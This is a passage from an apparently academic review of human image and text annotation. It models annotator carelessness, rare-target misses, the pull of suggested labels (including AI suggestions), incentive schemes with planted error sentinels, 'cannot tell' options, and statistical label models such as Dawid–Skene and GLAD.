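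Visual search experiments, in which people say whether a target is present among other objects, suggest that people make careless errors on easy items. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, report that people looking for a T among Ls miss 5–10% of the Ts, though all are clearly visible. They cite evidence that these misses are largely random, since missing a T once barely changes the chance of missing it when the same display returns. But some misses depend on the target. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes experiments in which people saw each display twice. They missed the target both times in 4.8% of displays of one kind, as chance would predict, but in 17.8% of displays of another kind, well above chance.

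These searchers also answer "absent" when they give up early, rather than guessing at random, and that answer is correct whenever there is no target. If annotators who stop looking leave pictures unticked, a CONTAINS grid will have more missed objects than wrong ticks, and the (1 − η)/K term will misdescribe their errors.

### Satisficing and pay

In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick used Simon's idea of satisficing to explain similar shortcuts in surveys. Some respondents choose the first reasonable option, some say they don't know, and some answer at random. Krosnick argued that these shortcuts are more likely when a question is hard, or when the respondent has less ability or motivation. Only random answering fits the coin-toss model. If an annotator chooses the first reasonable option, the label depends on the order of the list, and the annotator may still pass every check that uses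 obvious pictures.

If limited effort is a response to incentives, paying more should improve the labels. In the example with 80% Scotch terriers, a requester could pay 2 for a correct "Lhasa apso" and still pay 1 for a correct "Scotch terrier". The model then predicts that accuracy on Lhasa apsos will rise from 47% to 94% and accuracy on Scotch terriers will fall from 98% to 96%.

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) gives this prediction some support. People found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. Pay may also affect how people choose a breed name differently from how it affects their search of a display. An annotator who has never heard of a Lhasa apso can't name one without looking it up, however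 much they are paid.

In Liu and colleagues' theoretical model of pay, the annotator chooses η by weighing the effort of being careful against the expected payment, and the requester can check only n answers. They compare a bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Both leave the requester worse off than an ideal contract in which quality is fully visible. With steadily rising pay, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so checking twice as many answers halves it. With a threshold bonus, it shrinks more slowly, roughly as 1/√(n log n). The 40% cut-off that Tsipras and colleagues used for control images is a threshold of this kind and gives workers little reason to be more careful once they expect to pass.

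### Missing what is rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people become very inaccurate when targets are rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, when targets appear in at most a tenth of displays, untrained people can miss 40% or more of them. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

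Rational inattention predicts such misses, but so does a simpler theory. People who know that targets are rare should want more evidence before answering "present", even if they look just as carefully at every display. The theories differ on whether people also look less. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people typically give fewer "present" answers, both right and wrong, and seem to stop searching sooner when a display has no target.

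In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) made targets seem more common. They had 102 students look for a T among Ls in displays of 12 letters. Only 10% of the displays contained a T. In one block of trials, the students also saw 50 extra displays, which contained a T much more often, and learned after each one whether a T had been there. In that block they found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and took longer to decide that a T was absent, 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76. Another experiment in the paper suggested that the improvement came from thinking Ts were more common, not from the feedback alone.

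Extra time may not be the whole explanation. When Becker and colleagues tracked people's eyes during a search for two targets, the extra displays drew attention toward items that resembled the more frequent target but didn't change how many items people inspected. This is compatible with rational inattention, in which people can choose what to look for as well as how much to look. It is harder to explain with a lower β, which makes choices noisier but doesn't specify where people look.

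Changing the question can also reduce misses of rare targets. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item most like the target instead of answering "present" or "absent". They no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones. In a later experiment, people also had to say whether the item they had picked really was a target, and they again missed rare targets more often. CONTAINS workers can leave a picture blank, while CLASSIFY annotators have to name a main object, so CLASSIFY annotators may be less prone to missing rare classes.

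Annotators can adjust to a class's frequency only if they have some idea what it is. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, showed novices and medical professionals pictures of white blood cells and asked whether each was a blast cell, which can be a sign of leukemia. Blast cells made up half of the first 120 pictures in each block and a fifth of the next 240. When participants learned after each answer whether they were right, both groups became more reluctant to answer "blast" as blasts became rarer, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, the change in frequency had little or no effect on either group.

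The novices' reluctance to answer "blast" also carried over from one block to the next. Twelve of them had feedback in the first block and none in the second. They were still reluctant at the start of the second block, when half the cells were blasts again, and they stayed reluctant. A label can therefore depend on the pictures an annotator saw in an earlier batch.

Among these twelve participants, the frequency of blasts had no detectable effect on d′, a standard index of how well they could tell the two kinds of cell apart. They may still have looked less carefully when one kind was rare, because rational inattention predicts only a small change in d′. In the worked example, d′ falls from 2.36 to 2.07 when the rarer class goes from 50% to 20% of pictures, a drop that could easily go undetected in a group of twelve.

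Rarity can also have the opposite effect, making people apply a label more readily. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, studied how feedback determines which way judgements shift. In one task, people judge whether dots on a range from blue to purple are blue. When blue dots become rare and people get no feedback, they call more of the ambiguous dots blue. ImageNet workers rarely got feedback on individual pictures, and the boundaries between the breeds they judged were often unclear. A worker who finds few Lhasa apsos in a grid might therefore start ticking other long-haired dogs instead of missing the real Lhasa apsos.

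### Response times and clicks

A labelling website can record how long an annotator looked, which the label itself doesn't show. In *Neglected Free Lunch*, Han, Choe and colleagues repeated the labelling of ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images and saved the workers' mouse movements and clicks, with their times. They kept the original grid format, and the pool of candidates contained three new Flickr pictures for every ImageNet picture. One worker judged each image, at a total cost of $24,000, whereas the ten workers per image used in the original procedure would have cost $240,000.

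The workers selected 86.7% of the ImageNet pictures again. The rest include pictures they missed through carelessness, pictures whose label they honestly disagreed with, and pictures whose original label was wrong. One answer per picture isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

Where workers clicked gives some evidence of attention. They could select a picture by clicking anywhere on it, and for selected pictures with a box drawn around the object, 82.9% of clicks fell inside the box. This suggests that workers usually noticed where the object was, though it doesn't show that they checked details such as a dog's breed. Photographed objects are also often centered, so a worker who always clicked the middle of the picture would hit many of the boxes too. A better test would compare the clicks with the center of each picture, especially where the object is off to one side.

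Response times could help identify answers given without thought. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe discarded answers that took more than four seconds and answers that came within 200 milliseconds, which is hardly enough time to process a picture. The discarded answers made up only 1.2% of the total, but the novices were wrong on 32% of pictures, so most errors were not instant guesses.

Han and colleagues suggest that completion times might also show which pictures are difficult, but they didn't test this. A slow answer could mean that the picture was hard, the worker was careful or the worker had taken a break. In a grid, the time between two clicks also includes the time spent on every picture the worker looked at and left blank. The sample ImageNet record that Han and colleagues print gives times in whole seconds, which is too coarse to separate a glance from a careful look. Measuring effort on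 each picture would require showing pictures one at a time, timing them more precisely and giving the same worker both easy and hard ones.

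## Defaults and suggested labels

In an ImageNet grid, an unticked picture counts as a "no" even if the annotator never looked at it. This "no" is a default, which is the answer recorded if the annotator does nothing or accepts a suggested answer. Four features of labelling tasks create defaults or change what they mean.

| Feature of the task | What goes on record without any effort | What the annotator may have thought |
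|---|---|---|
| A grid of pictures to tick | "no" | the class is absent, it might be there, or nothing, because they never looked |
| One proposed class to accept or reject | nothing until they answer, but "yes" is often the easiest answer | the class fits, or it seems close enough |
| A label that a model has already filled in | the model's label | the label is right, or nothing, because they never checked |
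| No "cannot tell" button | a guess, or whatever other default the task has | they could not tell |

ImageNet's grids proposed a class, which encouraged workers to accept it, but set the default answer to "no", which favored rejection. Tsipras and colleagues call the question "somewhat leading", and their workers often accepted several classes for the same image. Yet a worker who did nothing rejected the whole grid. A tick therefore shows that someone acted on the image, but a blank may be uninformative. A label that a model filled in and the annotator left unchanged may also be uninformative.

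### Two models of a default

Suppose an annotator chooses between a suggested label and one rival. Let g be β times the amount by which the suggested label's utility exceeds the rival's, so g is negative if the annotator finds the suggestion worse. Without a default, the annotator picks the suggested label with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−g)).

A default may make the suggested label more attractive, for example because accepting it saves typing. The bonus model adds a constant d to its utility, measured in the same units as g:

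P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g + d)))

This multiplies the label's strength by exp(d), much as an answer's overall share does in rational inattention. Alternatively, a share s of annotators may accept the suggestion without looking, while the rest choose as if there were no default. This never-look model gives

P(accept) = s + (1 − s) / (1 + exp(−g))

If an annotator finds the suggested label 1 nat worse than the alternative, they choose it 27% of the time when it isn't the default. Making it the default raises this to 62% if the default adds a bonus of 1.5 nats to the label's utility, or if 48% of annotators accept the default without looking. The two models' predictions differ when the suggested label is much worse than the alternative.

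| Suggestion compared with its rival | No default | Bonus of 1.5 | 48% never look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nats worse | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| 2 nats worse | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 1 nat worse | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| equally good | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 4 nats better | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Recovering annotators' own judgements requires knowing which model applies. If 49% of annotators accept a suggested label, the never-look model implies that only 2% would have chosen it unprompted, while the bonus model implies 18%.

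### Randomising the suggestion

Ordinary labelling data rarely distinguish the two models, because the suggestions come from a classifier that is usually right. Most suggestions therefore fall near the bottom of the table, where both models predict that almost everyone accepts them.

An experimenter can fix this by randomizing which annotators see a suggestion and varying the suggested labels from the best available to plainly wrong. The experimenter can then estimate g for each label from the annotators who see no suggestion. Under the bonus model, a suggestion raises the log-odds of choosing the suggested label by d, however bad the label is. Under the never-look model, the acceptance rate never falls below s. If 20 annotators see a suggestion that is 4 nats worse than its rival, the bonus model predicts one or two acceptances and the never-look model predicts about ten. If both effects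 operate at once, the experimenter needs suggestions of at least two different qualities to estimate d and s.

An annotator can reasonably favor a suggested answer if they treat the suggestion as evidence. Suppose the question has two possible answers and the annotator believes that suggestions are right 82% of the time, independently of their own impression. By Bayes' rule, the suggestion adds log(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5 nats, to the log-odds of the suggested answer. If the annotator chooses each answer with the probability they assign to it, their choices match the bonus model with d = 1.5.

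Varying the quality of the suggestions helps test this explanation. Annotators who treat suggestions as evidence should follow them less after seeing several bad ones, and should ignore them if they know the suggestions are random. In both cases, accepting a suggestion would still appeal to annotators as a way to save some typing.

### How far suggestions move annotators

In *Label Smarter, Not Harder*, Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023) analyzed a user study in which people labeled images with and without a proposed class. On all four datasets, annotators chose the proposed class more often when they saw the proposal. The offset δ in the last column comes from a formula that Schmarje and colleagues fitted to the answers.

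| Dataset | Share for the class, no proposal | Share with the proposal | Offset δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8% | 78.6% | 0.10 |
| Turkey | 73.3% | 78.0% | 0.22 |
| MiceBone | 73.2% | 85.0% | 0.36 |
| Plankton | 86.2% | 91.9% | 0.58 |

The acceptance rate, A, rose almost in a straight line with P, the share of people who would have chosen the class anyway. The formula is A = δ + (m − δ)P, where m is a ceiling close to 1. When m = 1, this is the never-look model, in which δ is the share of people who accept without looking.

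The wide range of δ makes that interpretation doubtful, because it would mean people were six times as likely to skip looking at plankton as at CIFAR-10 pictures. Schmarje and colleagues suggest that people accept unlikely proposals more readily when image quality is low. They compared their formula with six others, but none added a bonus to utility. The proposals were also mostly good ones, which people would have chosen 73% to 86% of the time on average, so they are a weak test of how people respond to a plainly wrong suggestion.

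Reversing the formula gives a correction, P = (A − δ)/(m − δ). If 80% of annotators accept a MiceBone proposal and m = 0.99, the corrected share is about 70%. The other 30% goes to the remaining classes in proportion to the answers of people who rejected the proposal. Together with a step that blends in typical confusions between classes, this correction removed 20% to 65% of the increase caused by proposals. Schmarje and colleagues used δ = 0.1 in most of their experiments, which may explain why it removed least on MiceBone and Plankton, where δ was much higher. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) applies the same correction to labels for objects in images, but leaves the answers unchanged if the proposed class got few votes, on the grounds that such a split already reflects real ambiguity.

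Suggested labels can influence annotators much more when a question has several defensible answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, people read 200 quotes from community conversations about health and vaccines in New York and marked which of 20 themes each quote contained. Five people judged each quote. Some worked unaided, and others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either as a text list or as labels already highlighted on the page.

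Without suggestions, a majority of annotators gave only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. All five annotators gave 8% of GPT-4's labels when unaided and 38% when the page highlighted them in advance. The suggestions also affected what a researcher would conclude. Unaided majorities found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 quotes, while majorities who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found it in 19.

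Schroeder and colleagues also scored GPT-4 against both sets of labels using F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of right labels it finds. GPT-4's average score was 0.47 against the majority labels of annotators who worked unaided and 0.79 against those of annotators who saw its suggestions. The model was the same, so the higher score reflects a shift in the annotators' labels toward GPT-4's. It is hard to say which set of labels is better, since the themes are open to interpretation. Annotators failed simple comprehension checks about equally often with and without suggestions. This is some evidence against widespread carelessness, although someone who copied a correct suggestion would pass such a check.

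*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) reports that model hints had a negligible influence on people labelling hateful posts. Agreement between annotators was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. This comparison is weak evidence of whether the hints moved people toward the model's labels, because it did not measure how often annotators agreed with the model. The same annotators had also worked with hints before they labelled the 500 posts without them, and may have learned the model's way of judging.

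### When a suggestion has a right answer

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task with known answers. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and asked whether the statement was correct. The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves and deliberately made some of them wrong. They randomly varied whether people who rejected a suggestion had to type the right value, whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% of people would earn a £0.75 bonus.

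Having to type a correction made people reject fewer suggestions, as the bonus model predicts when rejection takes more effort. They accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer right ones. Accuracy was 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that controlled for people's characteristics. The quality of the first three suggestions had no meaningful effect on later answers. People who use suggestions as evidence should have become more sceptical after three errors, but nobody told them which suggestions were wrong, so they may not have noticed the errors.

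The kinds of error people missed limit how much the never-look model can explain. Participants caught 82% of misspelled numbers, so at most 18% accepted suggestions without looking, if that share was the same for every table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. Most people who accepted one of these errors could therefore have caught a simpler one. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment can't show how many of the missed errors people would have made unaided.

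Wrong suggestions can also mislead experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with suggested categories that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were deliberately wrong for 12 of them. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

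Both default models can reproduce these figures. If each rating were a choice between the right category and one rival, and the two sets of mammograms were equally difficult, the inexperienced radiologists' results would fit either a bonus of 1.4 nats or a 60% share who never look. The very experienced radiologists' results would fit either 0.86 nats or 37%. Only a comparison of slightly wrong suggestions with absurd ones could distinguish the two models.

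*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists judged whether the proportion of tumor cells in a sample was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. In another 29, right advice led them to fix a mistake. The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include many in which the advice was right or the pathologist's first judgement was wrong. Committing to an answer before seeing the advice may also have reduced its effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of such effects seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their answers.

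Suggestions do not reliably save time. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, annotators took significantly longer without a proposed class. Schroeder and colleagues found no saving. Their annotators spent 54 seconds per quote unaided, 66 with labels highlighted in advance and 78 with suggestions as text. Part of this increase may come from an extra question asking the assisted groups to rate the suggestions.

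A gain in accuracy may also be due partly to how researchers score the answers. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with a classifier's help and once without it, 28 days apart. The classifier's help raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when answers were scored against the labels in the public collection that supplied the X-rays. The classifier was trained on the same collection, so students could be marked correct for accepting a mistake it had learned from those labels. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays independently. On the 27 that they found clear, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could easily be chance.

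### Better suggestions, less checking

Better suggestions contain fewer errors, but they also give annotators less reason to look for them. The rationally inattentive annotator who stopped looking once 88.1% of the dogs were Scotch terriers would also stop checking yes-or-no suggestions that were right more than 88.1% of the time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* calculates what it would cost a requester to prevent this.

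Suppose suggestions are wrong with probability p. An annotator chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a personal cost c(e), and catches a wrong suggestion with probability q(e). The final label is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). If the requester pays R for each right label, a little more effort raises the expected payment at the rate R p q′(e). The annotator stops adding effort when this equals the rate at which the cost rises:

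R p q′(e) = c′(e)

In a simple case with q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, the solution is e = Rp. Keeping effort at 0.8 then requires R = 0.8/p, so the payment R has to grow tenfold whenever the error rate p falls to a tenth. The paper proves that the required payment grows without limit under any rule that depends only on which final labels are right, including rules based on gold questions or on agreement with other workers. As p approaches zero, lazy and careful annotators produce almost identical labels, so no such rule can reward one much more than the other.

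The proposed solution is for the requester to plant errors in some tasks. With probability ρ, the annotator gets a sentinel, which is a task with a known answer and a deliberately wrong suggestion, and earns a bonus B for correcting it. In the simple case, effort becomes e = ρB, which doesn't depend on p. Planting errors in 10% of tasks and paying 8 for each correction keeps effort at 0.8. Annotators catch 80% of the planted errors, so the average bonus is 0.1 × 0.8 × 8 = 0.64 per task. In the table's units, that much effort costs the annotator 0.32.

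| Suggestions that are wrong | Payment per right label | Average sentinel bonus per task |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.64 |
| 2% | 40 | 0.64 |
| 0.2% | 400 | 0.64 |

The scheme works only if annotators cannot recognize a sentinel without checking the suggestion. The paper recommends creating sentinels by slightly altering the model's output or reusing real mistakes that earlier annotators corrected. Its experiments assume people respond to payment as the formula predicts, so they don't test whether real workers would.

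Beck and colleagues' results give two reasons for doubt. First, their bonus for accuracy had no meaningful effect, although it was small and most people could not expect to win it. Second, effort in the model only corrects errors, whereas real annotators sometimes reject correct suggestions. For one table in the experiment, only 21% of people accepted a technically correct suggestion. Planting more errors might also make annotators suspicious of good suggestions.

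Sentinels would still be useful for research because they are wrong suggestions that the requester assigns at random. If some were nearly right and others absurd, researchers could compare their acceptance rates to see whether the bonus model or the never-look model fits better.

### What a "cannot tell" option adds

Baltay and colleagues' panel judged 23 of the 50 knee X-rays to be indeterminate, but the students had to answer "positive" or "negative" for every one, though they could report low confidence on a seven-point scale. The classifier's apparent benefit came mostly from these 23 X-rays, where a student had little reason to prefer either answer and the classifier's suggestion could determine which one they gave. The panel's verdicts are uncertain too, since its members often disagreed before they discussed the cases.

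A "cannot tell" button distinguishes pictures that annotators are unsure about from pictures they disagree about. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and "cannot tell" 0.7, with β = 10. Every annotator thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely for one picture, while for another, half are 95% sure of "yes" and half are 95% sure of "no". Without the button, both pictures get an even split of "yes" and "no" labels.

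| Picture | "yes" | "no" | "cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| Half are sure of each answer | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

Removing the button also changes the balance between the other answers. If half the annotators are 95% sure of "yes" and the rest have no idea, 75% of all annotators answer "yes" when there is no button. With the button, about 91% of those who give a definite answer say "yes", because most of the unsure annotators press it instead of guessing. The pooled answers therefore violate IIA, even though every annotator follows Luce's rule.

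The loss is worse when the task also suggests an answer. If nobody can judge a picture, a bonus of 1.5 for the suggested answer turns an even split into 82% in its favor. A dataset user would see a large majority and conclude that the picture was clear.

"None of these" is a claim about the picture, unlike "cannot tell". *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (Liao, Kar and Fidler, 2021) added a "None of These" class for images that belong to none of the requester's classes. In simulations, labelling on a set of closely related classes stayed about as efficient when irrelevant images doubled the size of the collection. An annotator who can't distinguish two terrier breeds should not use this option, because one of the names is probably right. A blank in ImageNet's grid can mean "not this class", "cannot tell" or "never looked".

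Adding a "cannot tell" button gives annotators a new shortcut, since "don't know" is one of the answers Krosnick expected from people who want to save effort. Requesters can estimate how often this happens by including some pictures that anyone can judge, such as a clear photograph of a soccer ball. An annotator who answers "cannot tell" for one of these is probably not reporting doubt.

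## What can be inferred from recorded labels

A user who knows which answers an annotator could have given, and which of those took no effort, can use Bayes' rule to treat a label as evidence about the annotator. The strength of that evidence depends on the available answers, β and the user's prior beliefs.

### One label and two readings of the instructions

ImageNet's pictures of pickelhaubes often show a soldier whose uniform takes up more of the picture than the helmet. Suppose an annotator chooses "pickelhaube" over "military uniform" for such a picture. They may have taken the instructions to mean "name the main object", in which case "military uniform" had a utility of 2 and "pickelhaube" a utility of 0. If they took the instructions to mean "name the most distinctive object", the utilities were reversed.

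At β = 1, an annotator who reads the instructions as asking for the most distinctive object answers "pickelhaube" with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 1) = 0.88, and one who reads them as asking for the main object does so with probability 0.12. A user who started with even odds on the two readings should therefore give 88% to the "most distinctive" reading after seeing the label "pickelhaube". Jeon and colleagues use the same update for robots, which infer reward functions instead of readings of the instructions. At β = 0.25, the two probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, so the same label raises the user's probability for the "most distinctive" reading only to 62%.

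| Situation | Chance of "pickelhaube" if naming the most distinctive object | Chance if naming the main object | Belief in "most distinctive" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both names offered, β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 88% |
| Both names offered, β = 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 62% |
| Only "pickelhaube" offered, β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 50% |
| Both names offered, β = 1, prior belief 5% | 0.88 | 0.12 | 28% |

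The third row is closest to how ImageNet got its label, since its workers saw one class at a time. The helmet is there under either reading, so a tick is equally likely under both, and the label doesn't change the user's belief. The last row applies to a user who knows that the instructions plainly asked for the main object and so initially gives the other reading only a 5% chance. A single surprising label shouldn't convince that user that the annotator misread the question.

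In practice the user doesn't know β either. If β = 1 and β = 0.25 seem equally likely, the probability of "pickelhaube" averages 0.75 under the "most distinctive" reading and 0.25 under the other. Starting from even odds on the two readings, seeing that label raises the probability of the "most distinctive" reading to 75%. It provides no evidence about which β is right, because "pickelhaube" has a 50% chance under either value when averaged over the two readings.

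More labels help only if the user knows whether the annotators share an interpretation of the instructions. If all three annotators read the instructions the same way, three "pickelhaube" labels multiply the odds by 7.39³, or about 400. If each annotator interpreted the instructions independently, each label is evidence about one person's reading, and the three together are mainly evidence of how common each reading is.

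### Belief, reading and goal

The calculation above compared only two explanations. An annotator might also understand the instructions and think that the helmet is the main object, or might want to match an answer key and expect it to contain "pickelhaube". If each of these explanations gives "pickelhaube" a utility of 2 and "military uniform" a utility of 0, each predicts the label with probability 0.88, so no number of identical labels can change the odds between them.

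An experimenter can distinguish between the accounts by changing a factor that affects the predictions of only one of them. The table shows what each account predicts for the same annotator after such a change.

| Change to the task | Thinks the helmet is the main object | Thinks the task is to name the most distinctive object | Wants to match the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop the picture so that the helmet is barely visible | switches to "military uniform" | keeps "pickelhaube" | keeps "pickelhaube" |
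| Explain the question with worked examples | keeps "pickelhaube" | switches to "military uniform" | keeps "pickelhaube" |
| Pay a fixed amount and drop the answer key | keeps "pickelhaube" | keeps "pickelhaube" | switches to "military uniform" |

Real behavior would be less clear-cut than these predictions. For instance, worked examples might also change what an annotator thinks the answer key contains. But the predictions show why we can't determine what annotators meant from a dataset collected with one set of instructions, one pay scheme and one version of each picture.

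### Only differences, and only up to scale

Repeated answers determine only β times the gap between two utilities, so an annotator who answers "pickelhaube" 88% of the time may have β = 1 and a gap of 2 between the names, or β = 4 and a gap of 0.5. Jeon and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by treating β as known when the robot updates its beliefs. Adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change the probabilities, so that amount can't be inferred from the answers either.

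Recorded labels can show how one annotator's utility gaps compare across pictures, as long as β is the same for each picture. If the annotator chooses "pickelhaube" 88% of the time for one picture and 73% for another, the utility gaps are about 2/β and 1/β, so the first gap is about twice as large. Comparing two annotators is riskier because β may differ between them. If a second annotator chooses "pickelhaube" for the first picture only 62% of the time, they may have the same utility gap and choose more noisily, or be just as consistent and have a smaller gap. Calling the second annotator less rational assumes that both people have the same utilities.

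### People who are unsure and people who disagree

Suppose ten annotators label a picture, and seven answer "pickelhaube" while three answer "military uniform". Each annotator might be unsure and choose "pickelhaube" with probability 0.7, or seven might be certain of "pickelhaube" and three certain of "military uniform". One answer per person is not enough to tell these cases apart, and the pooled answers in CIFAR-10H have the same limitation.

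Asking the same people again can. Let p be an annotator's own probability of choosing "pickelhaube", and let p vary between annotators with a mean of 0.7 and a variance of v. The chance that a person gives the same answer twice is the average of p² + (1 − p)², which works out as

repeat rate = 0.58 + 2v

If everyone has p = 0.7, then v = 0 and 58% of people repeat their answer. If everyone is certain, v reaches its maximum of 0.21 and everyone repeats their answer. A repeat rate of 79% would put v halfway between 0 and 0.21. Ten people are enough to tell the two extremes apart, since ten people with p = 0.7 would all repeat their answers only 0.4% of the time.

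The formula assumes that the second answer doesn't depend on memory of the first. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) showed people batches of 27 small photographs from CIFAR-10, two of which were repeats. Only about 7% of people changed the label they thought most likely on the repeats. People in the CIFAR-10H study had disagreed about most of the photographs, so this suggests that much of the disagreement is between people who hold steady views. But the repeats came within one short session, so some people may have remembered their first answer.

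A person's labels can be consistent but wrong. Hasan, Eichbaum and colleagues (2022), who studied medical judgements by novices and experts, concluded that answers from two people are more useful than two answers from one person to the same question. This would be expected if part of each person's error stays the same each time they answer. Asking the same person again averages out slips and momentary doubts, but not a mistaken idea of what to look for. Hasan and colleagues also found that repeating the question helped more when its framing changed.

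### Other models of the same labels

The Dawid–Skene model, with its confusion matrix for each annotator, is one alternative to a choice model. GLAD (short for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties), from 2009, gives each annotator an ability a and each item an ease e. The annotator answers correctly with probability

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a e))

For two classes, this is softmax with ability as β and ease as the utility gap. Chew and colleagues' 2026 framework adds terms instead of multiplying them. The log-odds of a correct answer are the sum of a baseline for the item, the item's difficulty, the annotator's general tendency, the noise of the occasion and the personal deviation described earlier.

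The models can lead to very different conclusions from the same data. Suppose two annotators choose between two breeds in clear and blurred photographs. The first is right about 98% of the clear photographs (log-odds of 4) and 73% of the blurred ones (log-odds of 1). The second is right about 88% of the clear photographs (log-odds of 2) and has not yet seen any blurred ones.

| Model | How the annotators differ | Second annotator's predicted accuracy on blurred photographs |
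|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | each has one confusion matrix for all photographs | 88% |
| GLAD | the second has half the ability | 62% |
| Softmax with the same utilities | the second has half the β | 62% |
| Chew and colleagues' framework, without personal interpretations | the second has log-odds lower by 2 everywhere | 27% |

The Dawid–Skene figure is too high for anyone who finds blurred photographs harder. The 27% figure is worse than a coin toss, which makes sense for someone who misreads a cue but not for someone who is merely careless. An experimenter could easily collect the missing answers and see which prediction is closest.

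Ignoring the difference between clear and blurred photographs also leads to overconfidence. Suppose half the photographs are blurred and every annotator is like the first one above. Each mislabels 14% of all photographs, so the Dawid–Skene model predicts that two annotators will both be wrong on 2.1% of them. The actual rate is 3.6%, because both make most of their errors on the blurred photographs. If both name the same breed for a blurred photograph, the model gives odds of 36 to 1 in favor of that breed, but the true odds are 7 to 1.

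GLAD accounts for item difficulty but handles long lists of classes badly. As an item gets harder, GLAD's predicted probability of a correct answer approaches 0.5, whereas a person guessing among N classes is right with probability 1/N. Li, Ling and colleagues (2020) mention this objection in *GPM*. Someone who clicks at random among ten classes is right 10% of the time, so the product of ability and ease has to be −2.2. GLAD therefore gives them a negative ability, which in the model means deliberately giving wrong answers. On pictures twice as easy, it predicts that they will be right about 1% of the time, though they would still be right 10% of the time. A softmax over ten options with β = 0 gives 10% for every picture.

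GLAD's two numbers also describe only how often an annotator is right, not which wrong class they choose. A confusion matrix records which classes people confuse, such as when they mistake Norfolk terriers for Norwich terriers. This may be one reason why, according to Li and colleagues, comparisons on several crowdsourced datasets have generally found Dawid–Skene more reliable than GLAD, even though Dawid–Skene ignores difficulty.

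Li and colleagues' own model drops the assumption of a single true class. Each item has a distribution θ over the classes, and an annotator s answers seriously with probability ε_s. Otherwise, they follow a habit of their own, π_s:

P(y) = ε_s θ(y) + (1 − ε_s) π_s(y)

The habit can be clicking at random, always giving the same label or giving the opposite of the right one, so the model covers more kinds of careless answer than the coin toss does. It can also treat a 7 to 3 split as disagreement among serious annotators, with θ at about 0.7 and 0.3. But every serious annotator draws from the same θ, so the model doesn't distinguish ten unsure people from ten certain people who disagree.

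Chew and colleagues do try to separate these cases. Their example of a stable difference between people is a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, which one annotator marks true both times and another, who has less medical knowledge, marks false both times. Their example of a slip is the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, which one annotator marks true on one occasion and false on another.

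In the sentence-pair data described earlier, departures from the consensus also varied between occasions, with a standard deviation of 0.22 in log-odds. An item one standard deviation harder than average roughly doubles the odds of departing from the consensus. An annotator one standard deviation worse than average raises the odds by about 35%, and an occasion one standard deviation worse raises them by about 25%. The figure for occasions is the least informative because the data contain only two rounds of judgements. It probably reflects whether the four annotators as a group did worse in one round, rather than how much each annotator varied between rounds.

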